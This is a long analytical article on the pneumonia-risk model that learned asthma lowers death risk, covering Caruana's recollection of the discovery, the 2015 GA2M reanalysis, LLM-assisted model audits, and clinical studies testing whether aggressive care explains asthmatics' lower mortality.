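There may be an earlier mention. One likely place is Ambrosino and Buchanan's *The use of physician domain knowledge to improve the learning* (1999), which is about using doctors' knowledge to improve rule-based models. An implausible asthma rule would have been a natural example. Another is Caruana's *Case-Based Explanation for Artificial Neural Nets* (2000), which is about how hard it is to understand a network's predictions.

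### Caruana's account of the meeting

The fullest account of the discovery is in Caruana's 2017 talk summary. He was working on the project's neural networks at the time, and he co-wrote both the 1997 and the 2005 papers. RL was one of several programs the team was training on the same data, and "one night it learned a surprising rule". The team asked the doctors about it at the next project meeting. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor for someone with pneumonia, but after careful thought they said the rule probably reflected a true pattern in the data.

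They suggested that asthmatics with pneumonia had probably gone straight into hospital, and possibly into intensive care. Asthmatics probably also paid more attention to their breathing than other people did, so they noticed trouble sooner and sought help earlier. Once they reached a doctor, staff treated them as high-risk patients. In Caruana's telling, this early, aggressive care brought their risk of death below that of other pneumonia patients.

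The word "probably" appears repeatedly in this account. The doctors seem to have offered an explanation that made sense to them from their general experience of such patients. In the 2015 paper, Caruana and colleagues had stated as fact that asthmatics with pneumonia were usually admitted directly to intensive care. Neither account describes anyone checking the records to see how many were. The 2015 paper also leaves out the idea that asthmatics sought help earlier, which concerns what patients did before they reached the hospital.

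Caruana was in a good position to know what happened, but he was recalling a meeting from about twenty years earlier. His 2015 and 2017 accounts agree on the main points, but this adds little support because both come from him or from papers he led. The story has also changed slightly when retold by others. The North Carolina Medical Journal, introducing a 2024 interview with Caruana, attributed the asthma result to "other similar models", not to his own project.

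Some of the evidence does not depend on Caruana's memory. Caruana and colleagues trained a new model on the MedisGroups patients in 2015 and again found lower risk among asthmatics, so the pattern is in the data. Given how RL worked, it plausibly found the pattern too. Caruana and colleagues also thanked Cooper and Fine, both senior members of the original project, for their help with the pneumonia data and model. Both men therefore had some contact with the work in which the story first appeared, though this does not mean they endorsed it. Caruana's recollection is the only source for what the doctors said at the meeting and how sure they were.

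### The decision not to use the neural network

Caruana and colleagues wrote in 2015 that one goal of the project was a clinical trial to test whether machine learning could improve decisions about whom to admit. The neural networks were strong candidates because they were the most accurate models, but the team judged them too risky to use on patients and went ahead only with models it could read, such as logistic regression.

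The reason they gave was that a neural network might have learned similar patterns that nobody had noticed. This worried them more than the asthma pattern itself, which they listed several ways to fix. They gave pregnancy as a hypothetical example. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, a network might learn that pregnancy lowers risk and recommend sending them home. The team could look for such problems in a list of rules, but not in the weights of a network. Later in the paper, they wrote more simply that the asthma term had "prevented clinical trials" of the network.

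Someone reading the rules could still miss patterns in the data, because RL listed only rules that passed its thresholds. Caruana wrote in 2017 that RL had not learned any rules about chest pain or heart disease, although his later model linked both with lower risk. He believed that the old network had learned these patterns too. If so, the team was right to suspect that the network had other problems, but it could also have missed them in a rule-based model.

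The 1997 paper gives a more practical reason to prefer small models, which is that doctors could use them quickly and even on paper. Cooper and colleagues had already made a preliminary paper version of their nine-variable model and planned to test its accuracy. But they did not rule out networks, and suggested that another method could choose a smaller set of variables for the network to use.

They also outlined a possible trial. Researchers would randomly choose which clinicians had access to a decision aid when deciding where to treat pneumonia patients. The result would support the aid if the patients of clinicians who used it did at least as well as the others, and more of them were treated at home. The outline does not limit the trial to readable models.

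Caruana wrote in his slides that "we used logistic regression instead". This is broadly true, since the Pneumonia Severity Index came out of the same research and doctors still use it. But the asthma rule may have had little to do with the choice. Fine's team had already built and evaluated its logistic regression before the 1997 comparison, which used the model unchanged. Logistic regression was also the standard method, so the clinicians could well have chosen it even if nobody had seen the asthma rule.

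The 2005 paper is the hardest to reconcile with the later story. Its authors, who included Caruana, Cooper, Fine and Buchanan, presented a neural network model as the best predictor they had found. The model used all 196 variables, including the two on asthma, and averaged ten networks with 15,104 weights each. This made it far harder to interpret than the 1997 network, which had about 600 weights. Yet the authors wanted the highest possible predictive performance, and expected that hospitals could routinely use models like this one once enough patient data was available electronically, perhaps in 10 to 15 years.

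The authors thought the network might even make care safer for some patients. Doctors had treated 18 test patients at home whom the network would have admitted, and three of them had a dire outcome. They also discussed practical risks, such as doctors ignoring the network's advice or losing some of their own skill by relying on it. The authors did not mention the asthma rule or the danger of using a model that nobody could interpret.

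The two accounts can be reconciled. The 2005 paper estimated what a network could achieve, without putting one into use, and said that experimental studies would have to validate any such model first. Its data included outpatients, and it predicted dire outcomes, not only deaths. Its twelve authors may not all have agreed about the risks. Still, if the project had decided in the mid-1990s that unreadable models were too dangerous for patients, we would expect some trace of that decision in a paper recommending further work on such a model. The concern may have belonged mainly to some members of the team, or may have come to seem more important in hindsight.

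The 2005 paper addressed the underlying problem in general terms. Its estimate of savings assumed that patients moved from hospital to home would do just as well there. The paper described this assumption as reasonable because the network recommended home treatment only for patients at very low predicted risk and took many other variables into account. But if a patient's predicted risk is low because of hospital care, as the doctors had reportedly suggested was true of asthmatics, it doesn't show that the patient would be safe at home.

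In 1997, Cooper and colleagues planned to use the PORT data for models that predicted a patient's outcome based on whether they were treated in hospital or at home. The 2005 network instead learned to predict the place of treatment as one of its extra outputs during training, so a doctor could not enter "home" and see how the predicted risk changed.

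## What did the 2015 reanalysis with a readable model find?

The project's main papers do not print the asthma rule, so the best published evidence for the pattern comes from a model that Caruana and colleagues fitted in 2015 to the 1997 study's 14,199 inpatients, using the same training and test sets. Their model has a separate curve for each feature, so a reader can see how each one changes the predicted risk. It linked asthma, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with a lower risk of death.

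### How a GA2M works

The model is a generalized additive model with pairwise interactions, or GA2M, a method that Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013) had introduced in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*. Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a fixed weight. A GA2M instead looks up each feature on a curve and adds the results:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{\text{chosen pairs}} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

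Here $p$ is the chance of death, $\beta_0$ is a baseline score, $f_j$ is the curve for feature $j$, and $f_{ij}$ is a term for two features together, which researchers can draw as a heat map. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no pair terms. A curve can represent the risk from body temperature well, but a straight line cannot, because very low and very high temperatures are both dangerous.

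The curves are built up from small decision trees, each of which splits patients at a few cut-offs and gives each group a score. *InterpretML* (2019), which describes the current version of the software, and slides by Caruana, in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, give the main steps:

1. The program fits a small tree, using only the first feature, to the errors in the current predictions. It adds a small fraction of the tree's scores to that feature's curve.
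2. It does the same for each of the other features in turn, then goes round again many times. This gradual correction of errors is called boosting. Each finished curve is a sum of trees, so it looks like a staircase.
3. It freezes the curves and works out what errors remain. It ranks all possible pairs of features by how well they would explain these errors, then fits terms for the best pairs in the same way.

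Caruana and colleagues also used bagging, which means they trained the model on 100 random samples of the patients and averaged the results. They used the variation between the fits to draw error bars around each curve. The final model had 56 terms, one for each of the 46 features and one for each of ten pairs of features, chosen from 1,035 possible pairs.

Age and cancer show why a model might need terms for pairs of features. Among patients without cancer, predicted risk rose with age. Among those with cancer, it was highest for the youngest, perhaps because their cancers dated from childhood and had resisted treatment. Adding a single age curve to a single cancer score could not produce this pattern, because age would then have the same effect on the total score in both groups.

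The last step is to centre each term so that its average over the training patients is zero. For example, if the model scores asthmatics 0.22 below other patients and 6 percent of patients have asthma, centring gives asthmatics about −0.21 and everyone else about +0.01. The gap is still 0.22, and the baseline is adjusted to offset the shift. A positive score then means above-average risk, and a negative score means below-average risk. Researchers can also delete a term without changing the average score, which made it simple in principle to remove the asthma term.

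### From scores to probabilities

The scores are log-odds, so a doctor has to add them to the baseline before converting the total to a probability. Caruana and colleagues used a baseline of −2.197, which corresponds to a risk of exactly 10 percent, as a round figure for the death rate in the data. The conversion is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\text{total score}}}$$

The model gives an 86-year-old patient a score of about +0.35 for age. If every other term is zero, the total is −1.847 and the risk is 13.6 percent. A patient under 50 gets about −0.27 for age, and the risk is 7.8 percent. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point. One point raises the risk to 23 percent for a patient of average age and to 30 percent for an 86-year-old. The same age score therefore adds about four percentage points to an 86-year-old's risk without the fever and about seven with it.

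### How accurate was it?

Caruana and colleagues compared five models on the pneumonia data and on a much larger problem, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of going home. The table gives the AUCs.

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forests | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost (another boosting method) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
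| GAM (curves only, no pairs) | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GA2M | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The GA2M had the highest AUC on pneumonia and nearly tied for the highest on readmission. The paper acknowledges that the differences on pneumonia are small, and it reports no significance tests. With about 450 deaths in the test set, each AUC has a standard error of roughly 0.01, though comparing the models on the same patients is more precise than those standard errors suggest. The results support the more modest claim that the readable model was about as accurate as the random forest and LogitBoost.

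Much of the GA2M's lead over logistic regression seems to come from how the models handled measurements such as age. Medical experts on the 1990s project had divided these into ranges (64 to 68, 69 to 72 and so on), which the logistic regression used. When the team gave the GA2M the same ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01, which is most of its lead.

The table doesn't include a neural network, so it cannot support Caruana's 2017 statement that the new model was as accurate as the best networks of the 1990s. If those networks led logistic regression by about 0.02, as the 2015 paper put it, they would have scored about 0.863, slightly above the GA2M. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) later found some support for the claim in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*. They fitted additive models to the pneumonia data again and found them about as accurate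 as modern neural networks and boosted trees.

### Asthma, lung disease and chest pain

The 2015 paper shows the asthma term only as a graph, but the 2025 article states its size. After adjustment for the other recorded features, a history of asthma reduced the odds of death by 20 percent, chronic lung disease by 18 percent and a history of chest pain by more than 30 percent. The asthma reduction would take a patient from a 10 percent risk to about 8.2 percent. On the log-odds scale it is −0.22, roughly the difference between ages 82 and 70 in the 2015 model. This moderate effect would change the admission decision mainly for patients already close to the cut-off.

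Lengerich and colleagues also reported that these effects did not depend on the kind of model they used. This makes it more likely that the 1990s neural network had learned the asthma pattern too.

Caruana and colleagues suspected that lung disease and chest pain, like asthma, lowered predicted risk because patients with these conditions got care earlier and more aggressively. They wanted to investigate further before changing either term. Caruana added heart disease in later talks, and the slides for *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* also include an obstructed airway. "Heart disease" probably does not mean heart failure, which raises the risk score in the Pneumonia Severity Index.

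The size of the asthma term is less certain than it looks, because asthma probably also counts towards the patient's number of diseases. If so, the model can split asthma's effect between the two terms in many ways. For example, adding 0.1 to the score for each disease in the count and subtracting 0.1 per disease from the curve for the count would leave every patient's prediction unchanged, but shrink the asthma effect from −0.22 to −0.12. The predicted effect of having asthma is therefore the sum of its effects through both terms. The 2015 curve for the count was lowest for patients with no other disease, so the full difference between an asthmatic and an otherwise healthy patient is probably smaller than 20 percent.

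### Age and heart rate

The age curve was flat up to 50, rose slowly to 66 and then rose quickly, crossing zero at about 70. It also had small jumps at 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggested that the jump at 67 might be due to retirement, which could change how active people are, what insurance they have and how soon they seek care. The error bars were fairly narrow at that age, so the jump may be real. The researchers were less sure about the jump at 86, where the error bars were wider. Doctors might treat patients over 85 differently, or the jump might be an accident of the sample. Predicted risk also fell after 100, which the researchers attributed mostly to there being so few patients that old.

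These details disappeared when the team fitted another additive model with splines, which are smooth by design and showed only a general rise in risk with age. This model's accuracy was closer to logistic regression's than to the GA2M's, so the team thought the extra detail in the GA2M probably reflected something real. The difference in accuracy is fair evidence for the staircase curves as a whole, but not for any particular jump.

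The heart-rate curve was high for very slow and very fast rates and flat between 40 and 120. The flat part looked odd, so the team checked the data and found that no patient had a recorded rate in that range. If a hospital entered a true rate of 80, the model would return a score without data from any patient with a rate in that range. Testing the model on patients from the same database could not reveal this problem, because none of them had such a rate recorded either.

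Missing values also affected the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail. Patients without a recorded value had lower predicted risk, probably because doctors tend not to order the test for people who look well. As with asthma, the data reflects doctors' judgement as well as the patient's condition.

Caruana and colleagues warned readers not to treat the curves as evidence of causes. The model describes correlations, and if researchers added or removed features and retrained it, the remaining curves would change. A jump like the one at age 67 could come from overfitting, other features in the model, something nobody recorded, or a real change such as retirement. Researchers could use the curves to spot such jumps, but the authors said that explaining them would take further data analysis.

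### How readable is it?

The pneumonia model has 56 terms, few enough for a doctor to look through them all. The readmission model has 4,456, and the paper explained its predictions by showing the six terms that added most to each patient's risk. One patient had a 93 percent predicted chance of returning, mainly because of many earlier hospital stays. The six scores shown for this patient add up to about 1.5 points, but the difference between the average readmission rate and 93 percent is almost 5 points. The remaining terms made up more than two-thirds of that difference.

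*BAM* (2026) argues that the terms for pairs can have such complex shapes that the whole model becomes hard to interpret. It restricts each term to a simple ellipse.

The method is now better known as the explainable boosting machine (EBM), the name *InterpretML* gave its free software version. People also use it well outside medicine. For example, *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) uses EBMs to control wind turbines. It proposes training the most accurate model first, then removing or adding terms on an expert's advice, even if this makes the model somewhat less accurate.

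### Treatment effects in other data

Lengerich and colleagues later looked for signs of treatment in the curves for laboratory tests and vital signs. They posted the work in 2022 as *Death by Round Numbers* and published it in a journal in 2025. They reasoned that doctors often start a treatment when a measurement passes a memorable number. Suppose doctors start an effective treatment once creatinine, another sign of failing kidneys, passes 5. A patient at 5.1 is sicker than one at 4.9 but gets treated, so may be less likely to die. If doctors follow the threshold strictly, the risk curve drops suddenly at 5. If they follow it loosely, the curve peaks and then declines more gradually. The team reproduced both shapes in simulations.

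They then wrote two tests to search for these shapes automatically. One replaces a sudden step in the curve with a straight slope and compares how well the two versions fit the outcomes. The other looks for places where a rising curve begins to fall, but ignores U-shaped curves because the bottom of the U is usually the healthy range. Neither test is much use for a yes-or-no feature like asthma, which has only two values and therefore no curve. To recognize the asthma term as a problem, someone has to know that asthma ought to raise the risk.

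In the pneumonia data, risk rose abruptly when systolic blood pressure fell below 80 and declined when creatinine was above 5. That database was not built to study treatment, so the team turned to three versions of MIMIC, a set of intensive-care records from one hospital. Together the versions cover about three decades, and the largest has 76,540 hospital stays. In all three, the risk linked to blood sodium began to fall at 150 units, although more sodium should be more dangerous. Patients above 155 had a lower risk than patients at 145, the top of the healthy range.

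The newest MIMIC data also include treatments, so the team could check whether care changed at the same points as risk. Patients received more water and electrolytes once their sodium was around 150. Risk was highest at creatinine levels between 3 and 5 and then fell sharply, while use of continuous dialysis jumped at 3 and again at 6. This is better evidence than the 1990s project had for asthma, because it covers treatment as well as outcomes.

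The pattern still does not prove that the treatment caused the fall in risk. Many patients with very high creatinine may be on long-term dialysis, for whom such a reading is normal, while a reading of 4 in someone else can mean that their kidneys have just failed. The two groups would then differ in how suddenly they became ill as well as in their treatment. "Intelligible Models for HealthCare" said that prospective studies would be needed to determine what causes these patterns.

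Some patterns changed over the decades. In the newer MIMIC data, the jumps in risk at ages 50, 55 and 60 were smoother, though the jump at 80 remained, and the creatinine pattern was stronger. A model trained on one period could therefore be wrong about the next, even at the same hospital.

### Checking the curves with language models

Experts need a long time to check a model with dozens of curves, so researchers have tried using large language models to do it. In *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs*, Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 read an additive model of the pneumonia data one graph at a time and list anything surprising. The list included heart rate, systolic blood pressure, albumin, creatinine, sodium and a type of white blood cell. Asthma, lung disease and chest pain were not on it, even though GPT-4's training data may have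 included papers about the asthma case.

One item on the list was a false alarm. GPT-4 flagged as surprising that risk fell as blood pressure rose, but very low blood pressure is a well-known danger sign in pneumonia. When asked for the average risk of an 82-year-old, GPT-4 also wrongly converted the age score of 0.29 directly into a probability of 57.2 percent, without adding the baseline. The paper called this correct, but with a baseline of about −2.2 the answer is about 13 percent. *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models* (Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues, 2024) tested simpler skills and found that GPT-4 read 64 of 75 values correctly from such graphs and identified the largest jump in 27 of 31.

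These tests did not show how many real flaws a language model would miss. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) planted the flaws themselves. They trained eight models, including EBMs and neural networks, on data from a large stroke trial, then made 24 copies with one flaw each. Some flaws made a known risk factor lower the predicted risk, much as asthma did in the pneumonia models. GPT-6 Astra audited each copy three times, using only the predictions it requested. It found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs, including every run on a neural network.

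All three misses were on the same copy, which had the smallest reversed effect, a log-odds effect changed from +0.29 to −0.29. The asthma effect in the pneumonia data, at −0.22, is even smaller in magnitude. One missed flaw cannot establish a limit, but it suggests that an effect the size of the asthma term could be hard to spot this way. The prompt also told GPT-6 Astra which kinds of problem to look for, guidance that GPT-4 was not given. A script that Liu and Yang wrote for this task found all 24 flaws using a list of known risk factors.

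The language model also reported many minor problems. It listed an average of 22.5 problems per run on the EBMs, most of them small steps in the staircase curves. Across all the models, 60 percent of the reports that the researchers could check failed the test they had set in advance, usually because the step was real but too small to count. But when GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw, it nearly always put it at the top of the list.

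Liu and Yang also tested whether unexpected patterns in the unaltered models held in patients who joined the trial later. Only 11 percent of the patterns GPT-6 Astra listed held, compared with 6 percent of random pairs of features. This check is a good way to remove patterns that are only noise, but it would probably not have removed the asthma pattern. If asthmatics survived more often because of how hospitals treated them, the pattern would have held in later patients for as long as the treatment stayed the same.

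## Does aggressive care explain the lower death rate?

The Pittsburgh doctors explained the asthma rule by saying that asthmatics seek help sooner, doctors admit them more readily, and hospital staff treat them more intensively. Neither the Pittsburgh papers nor the 2015 reanalysis reports a test of any of these claims. Later studies of pneumonia and other infections give some support to the claim that asthmatics seek help sooner, but very little to the idea that more of them went to intensive care. These studies also leave several rival explanations open.

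The MedisGroups data covered only inpatients, so admission itself can't be the treatment that asthmatics got and other patients missed. Admitting asthmatics more readily could lower their death rate in only two ways. Their treatment may have started earlier, or hospitals may have admitted asthmatics who were less ill to begin with, in which case the treatment need not have helped them at all. Caruana and colleagues also wrote in 2015 that asthmatics have a much higher risk if they are not hospitalized. That is medically plausible, but a database without outpatients could not show it.

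### Other possible explanations

Asthmatics with pneumonia may die less often because they are younger than other patients, or less likely to have a second illness that kills them. This explains at most part of the difference in the Pittsburgh data, because the additive model still gave asthmatics 20 percent lower odds of death after adjusting for age, cancer, heart failure and the other recorded features. But the adjustment is limited by the detail in the records. "Cancer", for example, was a yes-or-no variable that did not separate early tumours from terminal ones.

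Asthmatics may also have had milder pneumonia when they were admitted. The model adjusted for vital signs and laboratory results, which should remove some of this difference but probably not all of it. The same adjustment could hide a real benefit of treatment, because the database held each patient's most abnormal values from the first 48 hours. If prompt care stopped an asthmatic's blood oxygen from falling, that benefit would appear in the model as milder illness.

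Some of the asthmatics may have had only mild pneumonia, or none. An asthma attack also causes coughing and breathlessness, and it usually responds well to treatment. The team selected patients by their principal diagnosis, and apparently not all of them had a positive chest X-ray, since that was one of the 46 variables. A doctor could have recorded an asthma attack with a doubtful X-ray as pneumonia.

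The gaps in the charts could also produce the pattern if the charts were missing asthma more often for the sickest patients. These omissions would not have to be very common. Suppose 1,000 inpatients have asthma and 100 of them die. If asthma is missing from the charts of 30 percent of those who die and 10 percent of those who survive, the database will show 880 patients with asthma and 70 deaths. Their death rate will appear to be 8 percent instead of 10, and their odds of death will appear 22 percent lower than they really are, about the size of the effect in the additive model.

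Finally, many asthmatics inhale corticosteroids, drugs that reduce inflammation in the airways, and these might limit the damage from an infection. This would be an effect of treatment that began long before the pneumonia. Probably fewer asthmatics used these drugs in 1987 and 1988 than in the later studies described below.

### How readier admission can make asthmatics look safer

A lower admission threshold produces a selection effect, a pattern caused by which patients entered the data and not by what happened to them afterwards. Suppose 1,000 asthmatics and 1,000 other people catch pneumonia. Both groups have the same mix of mild, moderate and severe cases, asthma doesn't affect the risk of death, and patients do equally well at home and in hospital. Doctors admit every severe case in both groups. The only difference is that they are more cautious with asthmatics, so they admit more of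 the asthmatics with mild or moderate pneumonia.

| Severity | People in each group | Risk of death | Asthmatics admitted | Deaths among them | Others admitted | Deaths among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 500 | 1% | 300 | 3 | 100 | 1 |
| Moderate | 300 | 5% | 300 | 15 | 200 | 10 |
| Severe | 200 | 20% | 200 | 40 | 200 | 40 |
| Total | 1,000 | 6% | 800 | 58 | 500 | 51 |

Among inpatients, 7.3 percent of asthmatics die, compared with 10.2 percent of the others. Asthma therefore seems to lower the odds of death by 31 percent, although the example assumes that neither asthma nor hospital care has any effect. A researcher who counted everyone with pneumonia, including those at home, would find 60 deaths in each group.

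Adjusting for severity removes the effect only if the records measure severity well. If they separated severe cases from the rest but not mild from moderate ones, asthmatics among the less severe inpatients would still have a lower death rate than the others, 3.0 percent compared with 3.7 percent.

### Asthma in patients with pneumonia

The largest difference comes from Switzerland. Dusemund, Chronis and colleagues (2014), in *The outcome of community-acquired pneumonia in patients with chronic lung disease*, used a national database of all hospital stays from 2002 to 2010. They matched 2,700 asthmatics with pneumonia to 2,700 pneumonia patients of the same age and sex who had no chronic lung disease and were admitted in the same month. In hospital, 1.4 percent of the asthmatics died, compared with 4.8 percent of the controls. The asthmatics' odds of dying were about 70 percent lower, a far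 bigger gap than in the Pittsburgh data, and age cannot explain it because the groups were matched on age.

The asthmatics also had a higher average score on an index of other illnesses, 1.7 compared with 0.7. The researchers took this as a sign that the controls were not sicker to begin with. But this index normally gives a point for chronic lung disease, probably including asthma. Without that point, the two groups' average scores would be about equal.

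Dusemund and colleagues also tried to test whether earlier medical attention explained the lower death rate. They reasoned that patients with heart failure are also closely supervised, so if supervision helped asthmatics, it should help these patients too. But 12.5 percent of the heart-failure patients died, compared with 9.4 percent of their matched controls. The researchers concluded that earlier attention was an unlikely explanation, though they called this evidence indirect. It seems quite weak, because heart failure makes pneumonia more dangerous, and supervision could have saved many of these patients without bringing their death rate below that of the controls. The database had no information on pneumonia severity, steroid use or intensive care, so the researchers could not test the other explanations.

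A smaller study with better clinical data did not find lower mortality. Terraneo, Polverino and colleagues (2014), in *Severity and outcomes of community acquired pneumonia in asthmatic patients*, followed 4,079 pneumonia patients, including 139 with asthma, over 12 years. The asthmatics were younger, with an average age of 57 compared with 66, and fewer of them smoked. Their pneumonia was less severe on admission by three measures, including the Pneumonia Severity Index, although their scores on that index were lower partly because it counts age. Yet they died at about the same rate as the other patients.

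These results conflict less than they seem to. At the Swiss death rates, about two of 139 asthmatics would die instead of seven, a difference that a study of this size could easily miss. Terraneo and colleagues also add direct evidence for two of the rival explanations, youth and milder pneumonia. They found the same mix of microbes in asthmatics as in other patients, which counts against Dusemund and colleagues' suggestion that asthmatics catch different and less dangerous infections. Asthmatics who regularly used inhaled steroids did no better than those who didn't.

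*Relationship between the Use of Inhaled Steroids for Chronic Respiratory Diseases* provides some evidence on admission thresholds. It covered 473 pneumonia patients who had asthma, chronic bronchitis or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a lasting narrowing of the airways usually caused by smoking). About half were treated at home. Patients on inhaled steroids were about twice as likely to be admitted as the rest, but no less likely to die within 30 days. Doctors may have been more cautious with patients on regular treatment, or those patients may have had worse lungs. Only ten patients died, so the study provides little evidence on whether steroids protect patients.

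*Additive effects of coexisting respiratory comorbidities on overall or respiratory mortality*, a Korean study by Yeo, Lee and colleagues (2022), compared 19,319 asthmatics with a control group of 77,276 people of the same age and sex. Asthmatics who had had pneumonia died at 1.59 times the rate of the control group. This figure mostly reflects the danger of pneumonia, not of asthma, because people in the control group did not need to have had pneumonia. It therefore does not contradict the evidence above.

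The same paper allows a fairer comparison. Compared with controls without pneumonia, controls with pneumonia died at 1.75 times the rate and asthmatics with pneumonia at 1.59 times the rate. Asthmatics with pneumonia therefore died at about 0.9 times the rate of controls with pneumonia, a difference that could be due to chance. Their rate of death from respiratory disease was higher, at 4.60 times the baseline compared with 3.01 for controls with pneumonia, but that category includes deaths from asthma itself. The researchers recorded pneumonia in the first year and then counted deaths over a median of almost nine years, so these figures don't measure survival of a particular bout of pneumonia.

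### Early admission and steroids in influenza

The best attempt to find the cause of such a pattern is a study of influenza. In *Differences between asthmatics and nonasthmatics hospitalised with influenza A infection*, Myles, Nguyen-Van-Tam and colleagues studied 1,520 patients admitted to 75 UK hospitals during the 2009 swine flu pandemic. A quarter had asthma. Of the asthmatics, 11.2 percent had a severe outcome (death or a stay in intensive or high-dependency care), compared with 19.8 percent of the other patients. The odds ratio was 0.51, meaning that the asthmatics' odds of a severe outcome were about half those of the others.

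The asthmatics were not obviously less ill when they arrived. More of them were in severe respiratory distress (68 percent compared with 35 percent) and more had low blood oxygen (45 percent compared with 33 percent). Pneumonia was equally common in both groups, at about 17 percent. Myles and colleagues therefore thought a lower admission threshold was unlikely to explain the lower death rate. Their evidence is reasonable, but breathlessness may not mean the same thing in both groups. In asthmatics it can come from a treatable attack, while in other patients it is more likely to mean the infection has damaged the lungs. Confusion or drowsiness, a more general danger sign, was less common among the asthmatics.

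The researchers then adjusted for possible causes one at a time to see which moved the odds ratio towards 1. Age, other illnesses, antibiotics and antiviral drugs made almost no difference, although asthmatics received both kinds of drug more often. How soon patients reached hospital and whether they had been using inhaled steroids did matter, and adjusting for both moved the odds ratio from 0.51 to 0.73. Asthmatics were more likely to arrive within four days of their first symptoms, and 53 percent of them had been using inhaled steroids, compared with 4.5 percent of other patients.

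Myles and colleagues concluded that early admission and steroids explained most of the association, which looks too strong. They had written that a full explanation should bring the odds ratio close to 1, but adjustment moved it only about halfway there on the log-odds scale, to 0.73. The result was no longer statistically significant, but its confidence interval, 0.45 to 1.17, includes both no difference and the whole of the original difference. The date of the first symptoms was also missing for 29 percent of patients. Early admission is also slightly awkward to adjust for, since people who come in early may get treatment sooner or may be less ill.

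The evidence on steroids is similarly mixed. Among asthmatics, 7.4 percent of those on inhaled steroids had a severe outcome, compared with 15.4 percent of those not on them. But the 51 non-asthmatics who used the drugs did no better than other non-asthmatics. *Allergic Airway Disease Prevents Lethal Synergy of Influenza A Virus-Streptococcus pneumoniae Coinfection* cites this as a sign that steroids do not themselves protect against influenza. They may instead control the asthma, or their use may identify patients with a confirmed diagnosis and a good doctor.

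Myles and colleagues favoured an explanation that combines treatment with a difference in illness. They suggested that some asthmatics came to hospital because the virus had set off an asthma attack, which hospitals are good at treating, rather than because the infection was severe. Their data on steroids given by mouth or into a vein fit this explanation. Among asthmatics, receiving these steroids in hospital was associated with about a third of the odds of a severe outcome, after adjustment. Other patients who received them had higher odds, perhaps because doctors gave them to people who were already very ill. *Patterns of systemic and local inflammation in patients with asthma* is also consistent with this explanation. It reports that asthmatics in hospital with influenza had lower blood levels of several inflammatory signals than other patients, although asthma was unrelated to the amount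 of virus.

In *Asthma in patients hospitalized with pandemic influenza A(H1N1)pdm09 virus infection* (2013), an American study of the same pandemic, Bramley, Skarbinski and colleagues reviewed the charts of 473 patients. Four percent of the asthmatics died, compared with 10 percent of the others. If intensive care explained the difference, we would expect a larger share of asthmatics to have received it, but 28 percent did, compared with 34 percent of the others.

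Bramley and colleagues raised the possibility that doctors sent some asthmatics to intensive care as a precaution. Their counts are compatible with this. Among asthmatics, 16 were on ventilators and 37 were in intensive care, compared with 69 and 108 among other patients, so the asthmatics in intensive care seem to have been less ill on average. Such a precaution might save a few lives, but it would also make intensive care look more effective for asthmatics than it was.

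In this study, unlike the British one, asthmatics were less likely than other patients to have pneumonia on admission (37 percent compared with 47 percent). Those who had it fared much worse. By the paper's counts, 22 of the 45 asthmatics with pneumonia died or needed intensive care, compared with 15 of the 78 without it. This limits what we can infer from influenza patients about the Pittsburgh patients, all of whom had a diagnosis of pneumonia. Most of the influenza patients did not have pneumonia, and they were also much younger, with a median age of 26 in the British study.

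### Sepsis and COVID-19

*Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compares patients who were all already in intensive care. It covers 2,469 patients with severe sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Their data came from MIMIC-III, one version of the intensive-care records that Lengerich's team used. Within 28 days, 21.6 percent of the patients with stable asthma died, compared with 34.4 percent of those without asthma. After adjustment for age, severity and other illnesses, the death rate with stable asthma was 0.65 times the rate without asthma.

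Direct admission to intensive care cannot explain this gap, because both groups were in intensive care. The asthmatics also do not seem to have been treated much more aggressively at the start, since 60 percent were on a ventilator on the first day, compared with 56 percent of the others. They could still have arrived earlier in their illness or received better care in ways the records do not show.

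The comparison has its own problems. Huang and colleagues put 17 patients with an acute asthma attack in a separate group, and six of them died. Excluding these patients lowers the death rate among the remaining asthmatics, but even with them included the rate is only 23 percent. Recorded COPD was also much more common in the comparison group, at 12.7 percent compared with 0.8 percent. The adjusted result hardly changed when the researchers added COPD and the other illnesses to their model.

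Huang and colleagues preferred a biological explanation. The immune response that drives much asthma resembles one that has helped mice survive abdominal infections, so asthma itself might offer some protection. If so, asthmatics should also die less often from infections outside the lungs. *Asthma is associated with a lower risk of sepsis and sepsis-related mortality* studied patients with pneumonia, urinary infections or skin infections in a sample of more than seven million US hospital discharges. But Huang and colleagues pointed out that the study adjusted only for age, sex, ethnicity, income and other illnesses, so it could not rule out that hospitals admitted asthmatics when they were less ill.

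Results for COVID-19 are mostly similar but less consistent. Shi, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Significant association between asthma and a lower risk of mortality*, pooled 38 Spanish studies with 260,351 patients and found an odds ratio for death of 0.78. It was 0.73 in studies of hospitalized patients and 0.97, or practically no difference, in studies where patients were under 60 on average. The researchers pooled unadjusted figures, so some of the gap may be due to age. They suggested, among other explanations, that doctors gave asthmatics more care because they considered them to be at high risk. The Pittsburgh doctors offered nearly the same explanation, and neither group tested it.

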